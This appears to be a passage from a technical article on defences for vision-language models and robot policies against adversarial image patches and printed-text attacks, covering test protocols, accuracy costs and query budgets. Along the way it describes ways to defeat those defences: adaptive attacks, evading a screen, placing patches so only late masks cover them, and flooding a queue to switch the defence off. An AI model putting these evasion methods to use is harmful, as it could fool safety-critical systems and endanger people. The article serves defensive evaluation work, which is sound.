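Suppose a van is parked in the loading bay, and an attacker wants the VLM to report that the bay is empty. The table shows invented results for 100 attacked images.

| System | Attacker's answer | Correct answer | Any other answer | ASR, attacker's answer only | ASR, every wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 92% |
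| Useful defence | 12 | 80 | 8 | 12% | 20% |
| Damaging defence | 5 | 10 | 85 | 5% | 90% |
| Always "I can't tell" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% |

By the usual definition of ASR, the system that never answers scores best of the four, and the damaging defence scores better than the useful one. Counting every wrong answer as a success for the attacker reverses the order, but ASR then no longer distinguishes successful attacks from errors the model makes because it can't make out the picture.

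The damaging defence would produce results much like SmoothVLM's in the two studies, with an ASR near zero under one rule and around 90% under the other. Such damage probably isn't the main reason for the reversal, though. On clean images, SmoothVLM noticeably lowers the commercial models' scores but preserves most of their performance, so masking does not ruin most answers. Many of Zhou and colleagues' questions also offer only two options, which makes a third kind of answer unlikely. Still, a count of all three outcomes would have ruled out this explanation, and neither study gives one.

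The same doubt applies to the best DPS results. Against BLIP-2, perturbations computed on a version of MiniGPT-4 succeeded on everyday scenes 96% of the time without a defence and never with DPS. BLIP-2 may have recovered the right answers, or it may have failed to process DPS's long prompt and written something irrelevant. Yang and colleagues do not report how many answers were correct.

### A test protocol

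The following protocol applies to SmoothVLM, DPS and similar defences that have no certificate. It uses the loading-bay camera's specification, a square patch of at most 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

1. Freeze the system. Fix the model version, the question, the image size, the number and type of views, the judge and the rule for ties. Use the judge that will run in deployment, which can't know the attacker's target. Then run the undefended model twice on the same attacked images. If some attacks fail the second time, that drop is not the defence's doing.

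2. Vary the patch. Test widths of 25, 50 and 71 pixels, which cover about 1%, 5% and 10% of the image. The largest exceeds the specification and shows how abruptly the defence fails beyond it. Place each patch in the centre, in a corner, on or beside the object in question, and at random. Report each position separately, because an average hides the worst one.

3. Include readable text of the same sizes. Use a false label, a false statement and a direct instruction, in several type sizes, and confirm first that they fool the undefended model. If they don't, as in Yang and colleagues' tests, the result says nothing about the defence.

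4. Attack the defence itself. For SmoothVLM, optimise over masks of the whole image, with 1, 10 and then 50 masks per step, and evaluate on masks that the attack has never used. For DPS, optimise through the crops and the final query together, and also try text written to be copied into the crop summaries. Zhou and colleagues ran no test of this kind. If the deployed model is closed, compute the patches on open models and transfer them, then continue the search using the closed model's answers. Run the checks described above for a broken search.

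5. Count three outcomes for every attacked image: the attacker's answer, a correct answer and anything else. Run the defended system on the same images without the attack as well, and count how often it gives the attacker's answer by chance. Have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some on attacked images.

6. Give a confidence interval for every rate. The percentages in Yang and colleagues' defence tests fit about 102 to 110 images each, although they sampled 500 per dataset. Ten successes in 102 give an ASR of 9.8% with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 17%, so even a result below 10% doesn't establish that the true rate is. To show with 95% confidence that an ASR is below 5%, a tester needs 59 attacked images with no successes at all, or 153 with three. For a limit of 1%, it takes 299 with none.

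The sample size in the last step is the number of separate images and patches. Querying one image a hundred times only measures how the vote varies on that image. When comparing two defences, the tester should use the same attacked images for both and count those on which only one defence fails. If the tester picks the worst of several patch positions, they should confirm the figure on a fresh set of images, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

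## Measuring what the defence costs on clean images

Attacks are rare in most deployments, so users mainly notice a defence when it gets ordinary questions wrong. Every view shows the VLM less than the original image does. How much this lowers accuracy depends on what the view leaves out, what the user asks and how the system combines the answers.

### What each kind of view loses

Random masks can hide fine detail. Suppose a delivery note gives a weight of "12.5 kg", and the decimal point is a single black pixel. If SmoothVLM blackens 20% of the pixels, black dots cover the white paper around the digits, and the VLM can't distinguish the decimal point from the other dots. Comparing the views pixel by pixel would reveal it, because it is black in every view while the other dots move. But a vote compares only the answers, and each answer comes from a single view.

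Crops remove context, so a VLM that is shown only half the bay will usually count too few pallets. *CAPTURe* (2025) measured a related loss by having VLMs count objects with and without part of the image covered. Every model did worse with the cover, and the average error rose by 6.28 percentage points on real images and 4.85 on synthetic ones. DPS should lose less accuracy here than a vote over crops, because its final query includes the full image.

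A covering mask leaves most of the scene visible but may hide the one object the user asked about. PatchCleanser lost only about one percentage point of clean accuracy on ImageNet, but questions to a VLM often concern something small. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked seven open VLMs yes/no questions about objects that were present, then repeated the questions with a black box covering each object. On POPE, a benchmark about which objects an image contains, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" 96% of the time with the object visible and 74% with it hidden. On MME, another benchmark, its rate of "yes" answers fell from 83% to 28%.

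As with the hidden pallet in the loading bay, each switch to "no" can make PatchCleanser return a wrong answer on a clean image. A VLM that guesses "yes" from the surroundings is still marked correct, but its answer no longer depends on the object. When Lan and colleagues replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of the images.

### When a vote repairs the loss

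Voting corrects errors that differ between views. Suppose the model answers correctly 80% of the time from a single view. If its errors are independent across views, a majority vote over nine views is right 98% of the time. If it fails on the same fifth of the questions in every view, the vote is right only 80% of the time, however many views are used. Errors can be close to independent across crops when the evidence is spread across the image. Random masks damage small print in every view, so errors in reading it are more likely to be shared.

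SmoothVLM as published gets no benefit even in the first case, because Sun and colleagues vote only on whether an attack succeeded and then pick a random answer from the majority. Its clean accuracy is therefore about that of a single masked view, which is 80% in both examples. A defender can avoid this by voting on the answers themselves.

Voting across views would work better if the model abstained when a view lacked evidence, but VLMs seldom abstain. Lan and colleagues added an explicit "unknown" option and blacked out three quarters of each image. Four of the seven models never chose "unknown", and none chose it more than 9% of the time. A model will therefore usually give an answer that counts as a vote even when the crop misses the relevant object.

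*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines the answers themselves, with little effect on clean-image scores. It queries the VLM on the original image and nine noisy copies, groups the ten answers into two clusters by meaning, and returns the most central answer from the larger cluster. On POPE, accuracy rose slightly for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and fell slightly for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Scores for longer answers on LLaVA-Bench barely changed.

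POPE is a poor test of lost detail. When Lan and colleagues blacked out half of each image, accuracy fell by only 5 to 12 percentage points. With three quarters blacked out, the models still scored 76% to 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. A good result on POPE therefore doesn't show that a defended model can still read a serial number.

### Losses by skill on MM-Vet

MM-Vet is a more demanding test, in which a language model grades free-text answers from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues used it to compare undefended models with SmoothVLM and LS-DPS, the version of DPS with a text checker. The table gives average scores out of 100.

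| Model | No defence | SmoothVLM | LS-DPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 57.3 | 47.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.3 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.8 | 53.1 | 67.8 |

The next table breaks the change down by skill, in points. One question can count towards several skills.

| Skill | Qwen, SmoothVLM | Qwen, LS-DPS | GPT, SmoothVLM | GPT, LS-DPS | Gemini, SmoothVLM | Gemini, LS-DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
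| Recognition | −6.8 | −2.6 | −13.0 | −4.0 | −13.2 | −1.0 |
| Reading text | −14.5 | −6.0 | −22.3 | +0.4 | −20.4 | +0.1 |
| Knowledge | −4.0 | +4.1 | −21.5 | −7.0 | −16.8 | −4.4 |
| Language generation | −1.8 | +1.0 | −23.3 | −5.7 | −15.9 | −4.0 |
| Spatial awareness | −13.1 | −9.9 | −18.1 | −0.1 | −23.0 | +1.4 |
| Mathematics | −26.9 | −2.8 | −27.3 | 0.0 | −24.2 | +3.9 |

Under SmoothVLM, mathematics scores fell the most on all three models. On Qwen and Gemini, the next largest drops were in reading text and spatial awareness, as expected if the views lose small characters and exact positions. GPT-4o-mini lost more on language generation and knowledge than on spatial questions, which missing detail doesn't easily explain. The cause might be how the implementation chose among ten free-text answers.

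These figures may also not show how much SmoothVLM generally worsens performance on clean images. Zhou and colleagues developed a competing method and ran their own version of SmoothVLM, which may differ from the original. All three models have also been superseded, and newer ones may tolerate damaged images better.

The points LS-DPS loses on clean images include any lost to its text checker. On GPT-4o-mini, a nearly identical checker without crops scored 67.0, so the checker alone could account for 2.3 of the 2.5 points lost. On Qwen-VL-Plus, the checker alone lowered the score by only 0.1 points, so the crops probably caused most of the loss, including the 9.9 points on spatial questions. Merely warning GPT-4o-mini of a possible attack lowered its score more than LS-DPS did, to 64.0.

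Small changes in the skill scores mean little. The undefended mathematics scores are consistent with a set of only 26 questions, so Gemini's 3.9-point improvement with LS-DPS amounts to one more correct answer.

### Noise can weaken safety training

Altering an image can also make a model's answers more harmful, even if nobody has attacked the image. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise (a small random change to every pixel) with a standard deviation of about a tenth of the brightness range. They paired harmless images with 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw out toxic language, and counted the responses that a classifier scored as toxic. The last four models in the table are newer ones from the paper's supplement.

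| Model | Toxic responses, clean image | Toxic responses, noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| InternVL2 | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 45.4% | 46.4% |
| Ivy-VLM | 29.9% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 43.9% | 51.5% |

The smallest increases could be due to chance, but all seven rates rose. More noise raised the rates further on the four newer models, to 46.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 42.0% on Ivy-VLM at the highest noise level. On MiniGPT-4, the rate peaked at 46.3% and then returned to 44.1% at the highest level. The test counts toxic text, not refusals, so it is indirect evidence that noise makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request.

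Su and colleagues seem to find the opposite, but they tested images that had already been attacked. When these were paired with harmful requests, their noisy copies and clustering lowered the average share of unsafe responses from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On MiniGPT-4, Wang and colleagues measured toxic response rates of 54% to 67% for attacked images. The rates fell to about 45% after they used a diffusion model to turn the attack pattern into something close to Gaussian noise. A clean image had a rate of 44% with noise and 35% without it. Noise can therefore make an attacked image safer even though it can make a clean one less safe.

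These results concern Gaussian noise and don't show that black pixels, crops or covering masks weaken safety training in the same way. A defender can check by sending harmful requests with clean images and comparing the model's refusals with and without the chosen views.

Fine-tuning on noisy images reduced the problem. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on safety examples and general questions with noise added to the images, it gave toxic responses 16.0% of the time on clean images and 16.5% on noisy ones. Only a defender who can retrain the model can use this method.

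### Measuring the loss in your own deployment

A defender should start with the questions users ask and sort them by where in the image the evidence for the answer appears. For the loading-bay camera, a test set might include four kinds of question.

| Question | Where the evidence lies | Views most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the main door open? | Across much of the image | Few |
| Is there a pallet in the bay? | One small object | Masks that hide it and crops that miss it |
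| What is the container's number? | A few small characters | Heavily masked views and crops that miss it |
| How many pallets are there? | The whole bay | Nearly all crops |

The next step is to run the undefended model without images to find out how many questions it can answer by guessing. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) calls the difference between accuracy with and without the image the visual gain. Averaged over nine open models, this gain was 46.7 points on the MMBench benchmark but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Even a defence that made every image useless would therefore typically lower accuracy on MMMU-Pro by only about 12 points.

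Dividing the loss by the visual gain makes different tests easier to compare. When Lan and colleagues blacked out half the image, Qwen3-VL-32B lost 9 of its 46 points of visual gain on POPE, or 20%. On A-OKVQA, which also tests world knowledge, it lost 11 of 39, or 28%.

The accuracy lost on altered views has to be measured because it can't be reliably judged by eye. Saxena and colleagues found that severe darkening lowered MMBench scores by only 1.6 points, while mild glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Resampling and geometric distortion caused the largest drops, up to 34 points, so a defender who uses crops should also test how the system enlarges them. The same distortion can also affect models differently. Heavy shot noise, which looks like the grain in a dark photograph, lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by 5.1.

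The defender then runs the same questions on the same images with and without the defence, and counts changes in both directions. Suppose that among 500 questions, 40 answers go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The net loss is 25 answers, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 8 points. The 40 new errors are worth examining, because the 15 corrected answers offset some of them in the net figure and they may all involve the same skill.

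The report should give the loss for each skill and highlight the worst, because an overall average can look harmless when most questions are easy. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, distortions lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's MMBench score by about 2.5 points on average, but the worst lowered it by 30.2.

False alarms and rejected clean inputs also count against a defence, including the clean episodes that CertVLA fails to certify. Zhou and colleagues tested MirrorCheck, a detector that compares an image with one generated from its caption. It scored 0.26 on MM-Vet, compared with 0.68 for LS-DPS, because it rejected many clean images.

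### When the defence pays for itself

Let $a$ be the share of inputs that carry an attack, $L$ the accuracy the defence loses on clean inputs, and $G$ the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. If every wrong answer costs the same, the defence pays on average when

$$a\,G > (1-a)\,L, \quad\text{or}\quad a > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

The table gives a rough calculation based on Zhou and colleagues' results. The values of $L$ come from the MM-Vet totals, using LS-DPS for DPS, and the values of $G$ come from the misleading images, all of which fooled the undefended model. The calculation assumes that the model answers correctly whenever the defence stops an attack, and that one MM-Vet point is equivalent to one percentage point of accuracy.

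| Model | SmoothVLM: $L$ | SmoothVLM: $G$ | Break-even $a$ | DPS: $L$ | DPS: $G$ | Break-even $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 10.0 | 9 | 53% | 2.5 | 69 | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9 | 24 | 41% | 2.5 | 61 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.7 | 12 | 57% | 1.0 | 61 | 1.6% |

These images suit DPS because most contain readable text. Against optimised patches, SmoothVLM's $G$ could be much higher. If $G$ matched the 67% to 95% recovery that Sun and colleagues report, a loss of 10 points would put the break-even share at about 10% to 13%.

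Few systems face attacks on even 1% of their inputs, so by this measure most should go without a defence. But the formula treats a successful attack as no worse than an ordinary mistake. If one successful attack costs as much as $C$ ordinary mistakes, the condition becomes

$$a\,G\,C > (1-a)\,L$$

Suppose one loading-bay image in 10,000 carries an attack, with $L = 0.025$ and $G = 0.69$. The defence is then worthwhile if $C$ is above about 360. An ordinary mistake might delay a lorry by a few minutes, while an attack that makes the VLM report an occupied bay as clear could kill someone, so $C$ could easily be that high. However, the defence can cause the same error on a clean image, for instance when a mask hides a person. The defender should therefore count false "clear" answers separately in $L$ and give them the same high weight as a successful attack.

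Even a favourable average may leave an unacceptable risk. If the camera processes 1,000 images a day, it will receive about 36 attacks a year, and a defence that stops 69% of them will let about 11 through. If a single success could be fatal, the operator needs a further safeguard, such as a sensor that stops the lorry whatever the VLM answers. The share of images that are attacked is also hard to estimate from past data, because an attacker can choose when to strike and may send many more once one has worked.

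## Counting queries and reducing them

A defence also needs a separate query for every view, which increases the total processor time and can increase both the delay before the user gets an answer and the price the operator pays. Providers of commercial VLMs usually charge by the amount of text and image data they process, so the price rises with the number of queries even when the delay does not.

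Suppose one query takes two seconds and costs one cent. Ten views then cost ten cents, whether they run one after another in 20 seconds or in parallel on ten processors in about two. Sun and colleagues note that SmoothVLM's views can run in parallel. DPS gains less from parallel processing because its final query has to wait for the crops' answers and their summaries. At two seconds per stage, its three stages take at least six seconds on any number of processors.

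### Queries for each method

| Method | VLM queries per input | Calls to a judge or text model |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothVLM, 10 views | 10 | 10 with a two-label judge, 0 for fixed answers |
| DPS | About 5 in total | Included in the total |
| LS-DPS | About 6 in total | Included in the total |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 36 if all labels agree, at most 666 | 0 |
| CertVLA, 64 masks | 65 if the first anchor passes, at most 2,081 | 0 |

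Zhou and colleagues report the figures for DPS and LS-DPS as averages. Three of the five DPS queries go to crops and one to the full image. The fifth probably shortens the answers or locates the main object for the adaptive crop. LS-DPS adds the text checker.

Judging the answers can take longer than generating them. Kadvil and colleagues ran SmoothVLM with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the VLM and a 27-billion-parameter language model as the judge, which took 52.7 seconds per image. In their own defence, captioning the original image and ten altered copies took 18 seconds, so the judge probably accounted for most of SmoothVLM's other 35 seconds. Clustering free-text answers by meaning, as Seferis and colleagues propose, takes nine comparisons if ten answers all agree and 45 if no two do.

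### Measured times

Zhou and colleagues report that SmoothVLM took about 232 seconds per image, LS-DPS took 72, and ECSO took 12. ECSO is a jailbreak defence that checks the VLM's answer and, if it seems harmful, replaces the image with a text description and asks again. These methods took much longer on a second dataset.

| Method | Seconds on Self-Gen (false captions) | Seconds on MM-SafetyBench (jailbreaks) |
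|---|---|---|
| ECSO | 12.2 | 113.8 |
| DPS | 71.0 | 216.0 |
| LS-DPS | 72.2 | 218.5 |

DPS took three times as long on jailbreak questions, probably because they invite long answers. ECSO took nine times as long, which would make sense if its extra steps run often on harmful requests but rarely on questions about cat breeds. Its 12 seconds therefore doesn't show how long a one-pass defence takes.

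Running time also depends on the hardware and the model. Sun and colleagues report that SmoothVLM with ten views takes under a minute, about a quarter of the time Zhou and colleagues report. An operator can reuse the query counts but has to measure the times on the intended system.

More queries don't help much if the answers all repeat the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues ran several simpler defences seven times on each image and took a majority vote, to match the computation used by LS-DPS. On Self-Gen, this raised ECSO's time to 75 seconds but lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 0.80 to 0.75. DPS reached 0.30 in 71 seconds. On MM-SafetyBench, seven votes with a warning prompt did slightly worse than one, with an ASR of 0.77 instead of 0.72.

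### SmoothVLM's two efficiency claims

Sun and colleagues call their defence more than 30 times faster than the attack, because computing one patched image takes about 30 minutes on an A100 graphics card, while defending against it takes less than a minute.

A service operator needs to compare computation time with and without the defence, because the attacker computes a patch once, while the operator runs the defence on every image, attacked or not. At Kadvil and colleagues' 52.7 seconds per image, a loading-bay camera that processes 1,000 images a day would need 14.6 hours of computation. Without a defence, at 1.8 seconds per image, it would need half an hour. The defence therefore takes about 29 times as long.

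The second claim compares 10 to 20 runs per image with the 100,000 used in classical smoothing. At 1.8 seconds per query, 100,000 runs would take 50 hours per image, but using only 10 to 20 means losing the robustness certificate.

There are also choices between these extremes. In Cohen and colleagues' method, if all $k$ runs agree, the lower confidence bound is $0.001^{1/k}$. With 66 such runs, not counting those used to guess the leading label, the bound is 0.90, enough for the radius of 0.64 in the earlier example. A defender who needs only that much protection against small full-image perturbations doesn't need 100,000 runs.

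### The number of mask pairs

The two-mask methods owe most of their cost to pairs. With $K$ masks there are $K^2$ ordered pairs, but applying mask 3 and then mask 7 produces the same image as applying 7 and then 3, provided that all masks fill their squares with the same colour. Applying one mask twice changes nothing after the first time. The number of distinct images is therefore

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2} + K = \frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

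Lu and colleagues use an 8 × 8 grid of masks in some of their CertVLA tests. These 64 masks form 4,096 ordered pairs but only 2,080 distinct images. Of these images, 2,016 have two different masks and 64 have one. A set of 16 masks gives 136 distinct images.

CertVLA's published pseudocode doesn't reuse predictions when the same masked image recurs. It queries the policy once for the unmasked image, once for each anchor and once for each ordered pair, up to 4,161 times in all. Reusing stored predictions cuts the maximum to 2,081. CertVLA still has to check all 4,096 ordered pairs, because its tolerance depends on which mask came first, but comparing two stored lists of numbers takes almost no time. Reusing predictions is safe only if the policy is deterministic, which the proof already requires.

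PatchCURE reduces the cost of each masked view instead of the number of views, by running the early layers once and masking their output.

### Stopping early

A system that runs its queries in sequence can stop as soon as the result is certain. In a vote over 11 views with two possible answers, six matching answers settle the outcome. If each view gives the right answer 95% of the time, independently, the vote needs 6.3 queries on average. If an attack makes each view equally likely to give either answer, the vote needs 9.3 on average.

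Early stopping gives up some of the speed of parallel processing, because a system that launches all 11 views at once has already used all 11 queries. A compromise is to run six views together and the other five only if the first six disagree. At 95% per view, this takes 7.3 queries on average and at most two stages.

PatchCleanser stops after 36 queries if all the labels agree. One dissenting view adds up to 35 more, for a total of 71.

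CertVLA tries its anchors in turn and drops an anchor as soon as it fails a comparison with a second mask. On an easy clean image, the first anchor may pass, which takes 65 distinct queries, including the one for the unmasked image.

An attack can make this search much longer. Suppose only mask 40 hides the patch, and the patch produces the same wrong action in every view where it is visible. Each of the first 39 anchors then agrees with second masks 1 to 39 and fails only at mask 40. If anchor 40 passes all its comparisons, the system will have made 845 distinct queries by then, or 1,665 if it follows the pseudocode without storing predictions. If anchor 40 also fails, perhaps because its mask hides the object to be grasped, the search continues through all the remaining anchors.

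Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, measured 265 milliseconds per decision for the undefended robot policy OpenVLA on RTX 4090 graphics cards. At that speed, 65 queries in sequence take 17 seconds, 845 take almost four minutes and 2,081 take about nine minutes. An attacker who knows the order of the masks can place the patch where only a late mask covers it. Shuffling the order for each input removes that advantage without affecting the proof, but it doesn't help when no anchor passes.

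### Screening images before the full defence

Most images carry no attack, so an operator can run a cheap check on all of them and the full defence only on those that look suspicious. If the screen costs $s$ queries and flags a share $f$ of images for a defence that costs $N$, the average cost per image is

$$s + fN$$

If a two-query screen flags 10% of images for a ten-query vote, the defense uses an average of $2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 3$ queries per image, compared with ten for voting every time. An attacker who triggers the screen on every image raises the average to 12, two more than without the screen.

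A poster that reliably looks suspicious can have this effect even if it doesn't fool the VLM. The operator therefore needs either enough capacity for the worst case or a safe way to handle overload, such as sending images to a person. If the system skipped the vote whenever the queue was full, an attacker could switch off the defence by flooding the queue.

VALD, Kadvil and colleagues' defence, has a screen that costs much less than a query. It makes ten mildly altered copies of the image with large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. The visual encoder processes them together with the original in one batch, and the language model doesn't run on the copies. If $z(x)$ is the embedding of the original and $T_k(x)$ is the $k$-th copy, the image passes when

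$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{sim}\big(z(x), z(T_k(x))\big) \ge \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is set so that 95% of clean images pass. If an image passes, the VLM answers from the original. If it fails, the VLM captions the original and all ten copies. A second check then compares the captions, and a text-only language model merges them if they still look suspicious.

For an image that passes the screen, processing time rises from 1.8 to 1.9 seconds, while the full process takes 22.9 seconds. The average was 3.8 seconds when 95% of the images were clean and about 12.8 seconds when half were attacked. On clean images, LLaVA-1.5's captions were about as similar to the correct captions with VALD (0.723) as without it (0.722), although a misread serial number would barely change this score.

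Using fewer copies is a simpler way to reduce queries, but the effect on caption scores depends on the attack. Against one full-image attack, VALD's captions scored 0.716 with either six or ten copies. Against another, which the attacker had optimised over crops, the score rose from 0.532 with four copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with 12.

If the screen misses an attack, the model answers without the defence. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the screen missed 8.8% of the images from one attack. Kadvil and colleagues found that running the full defence on every image barely improved the captions, so most of the missed attacks were probably too weak to matter. An attacker who knows about the screen could look for strong attacks that also pass it. If a vote stops 95% of the attacks that reach it, but the screen misses 9% of all attacks and every missed attack succeeds, the overall ASR rises from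 5% to about 14%.

Kadvil and colleagues tested only full-image perturbations. Printed words may be harder for this screen to catch, because if a sign stays legible after slight blurring or cropping, the image's embedding should barely change. The screen also needs the encoder's embeddings, which commercial VLMs usually don't expose. It needs a new threshold for each kind of image too, since it flagged more clean images when a threshold set on one photo collection was applied to another.

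Screening images before a certified defence also invalidates the certificate, because the proof doesn't cover images that skip the masks. PatchCleanser's own first round of masking avoids this problem because the proof includes it.

### Masking only selected regions

Another approach replaces the many views with a single view from which suspect regions have already been removed. *AMIA* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into 16 regions, uses a separate encoder to measure how closely each one relates to the user's text, and blacks out the three least related. It then prompts the VLM once to state the intention behind the request and answer it safely. The defense adds about 14% to the running time.

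Accuracy fell by about two percentage points on average across three VLMs and three ordinary benchmarks. A test on LLaVA-1.5-13B separates the effect of the masks from that of the prompt. "Attacks resisted" refers to jailbreaks with optimised images. The clean benchmark is MMVP, which tests visual details.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.3% | 40.4% |
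| Three random regions masked | 59.3% | 58.6% |
| Three least related regions masked | 62.7% | 60.1% |
| Intention prompt only | 63.7% | 78.5% |
| Least related regions masked, with prompt | 63.0% | 89.5% |

Clean accuracy was 3.4 points higher when the masked regions were chosen by relevance rather than at random, but the protection hardly changed. The prompt accounts for more of the protection than the masks, and a prompt about harmful intentions can't be expected to correct a false statement such as "the bay is clear".

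Three masks are also too few for the loading-bay camera's patch. If the 16 regions form a 4 × 4 grid, each is 56 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image. A 50-pixel patch crosses a vertical boundary at 84% of its possible horizontal positions, and a horizontal boundary at 84% of its possible vertical positions. It therefore touches four regions at 71% of all positions, where masking three regions can't hide it completely. An attacker can also print words related to the question on the patch, which makes AMIA less likely to mask it.

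### Suppressing suspect tokens

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, search for the attack inside the model. They blanked out short runs of image tokens in attacked pictures and found that most runs made little difference, while a few stopped the attack. Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), tries to find those few tokens without testing each one. If $e_j$ is the embedding of image token $j$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ is the model's last internal state before it chooses the first word, the score of the token is

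$$s_j = \big\| \nabla_{e_j} \|\mathbf{h}_1\|_2 \big\|_2$$

Each token's score measures how strongly a small change in the token would change the size of that state. GTM sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores to zero and then generates the answer. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass, which raised the average time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds and memory use from 15.7 to 17.0 GiB.

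Unlike VALD and AMIA, GTM was tested on bounded patches. On Qwen2-VL-7B, fixed patches 80 and 100 pixels wide succeeded at least 97% of the time without the defence and never with it. GTM was less effective against patches that changed position. One 320-pixel patch still succeeded 13.6% of the time with GTM, compared with 48.2% without it.

GTM reduces clean accuracy more than the paper's main text suggests. The main text describes "virtually no performance degradation" on MM-Vet, but an appendix shows that the score fell from 62.3 to 56.8. On HR-Bench-4K, which asks about tiny objects in very large photographs, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. GTM saves queries, but its MM-Vet loss is more than twice the largest loss that Zhou and colleagues measured for LS-DPS, although the two methods were tested on different models.

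Attacks also survived more often when the target text began with the same word as the model's normal answer (24.6%, compared with 0.9% otherwise). GTM comes with a theorem that its scores rank tokens in nearly the same order as their true influence on the attack. The theorem does not certify robustness, because it assumes that the attack moves the embeddings only slightly, whereas an unrestricted patch can change them completely. It also assumes that the internal state points in the direction that drives the attacker's later words.

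GTM doesn't remove the whole patch either. With 14-pixel tiles, the loading-bay image has 256 tokens. Removing 5% of them takes out about 13, but a 50-pixel patch touches at least 16. The encoder has also mixed information between tiles by this stage, which is why PatchCURE has to restrict its early layers. An attacker who knows the scoring rule can try to spread the attack over more tokens, and Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that penalises high scores to do this. Anyone adopting GTM should test it against this attack on their own model. The defender also needs gradients, so GTM won't work through an ordinary commercial interface.

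### Reusing a treatment while a robot moves

A robot's camera images change gradually, so a defence can reuse the result of one careful search over many steps. RECLAIM, Zhu and colleagues' defence, does this for VLAs. It looks for image regions that hold the policy's attention for a long time, after discounting the robot's own arm and gripper. It then tries treatments such as blurring, greying out or filling in each suspicious region. It chooses a treatment based on whether it draws attention away from the region and whether it makes the policy's next-action prediction more certain. The robot keeps the chosen treatment for up to 20 control steps before the next full search.

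On average, this took 2.1 queries and 549 milliseconds per step, about twice the 265 milliseconds without the defense. An ordinary step took 263 milliseconds, but a full search took 5.9 seconds, during which a real robot would have to pause or continue with an old treatment.

Reuse was also necessary for the defence to work. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the search at every step, queries rose to 9.6 per step and task success under attack fell from 52.9% to 4.2%, compared with 0% without any defence.

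With RECLAIM on, overall success on clean images barely changed, from 68.8% to 67.5%, but success on long tasks fell from 50% to 30%. That drop is only four runs out of 20, so it could be due to chance, but a larger test makes this less likely. With a plain grey square in view instead of an attack, success on long tasks fell from 32 to 17 runs out of 60 when RECLAIM was on.

RECLAIM needs the policy's attention maps and action probabilities, and trustworthy data on the robot's joints and camera. The patches in these tests also stayed at fixed positions, which favours a treatment that the robot reuses for 20 steps. On NORA, a second policy, the defence raised success under attack only from 37.1% to 40.1%, compared with 61.3% on clean images, so an operator can't assume OpenVLA's recovery carries over to another robot.
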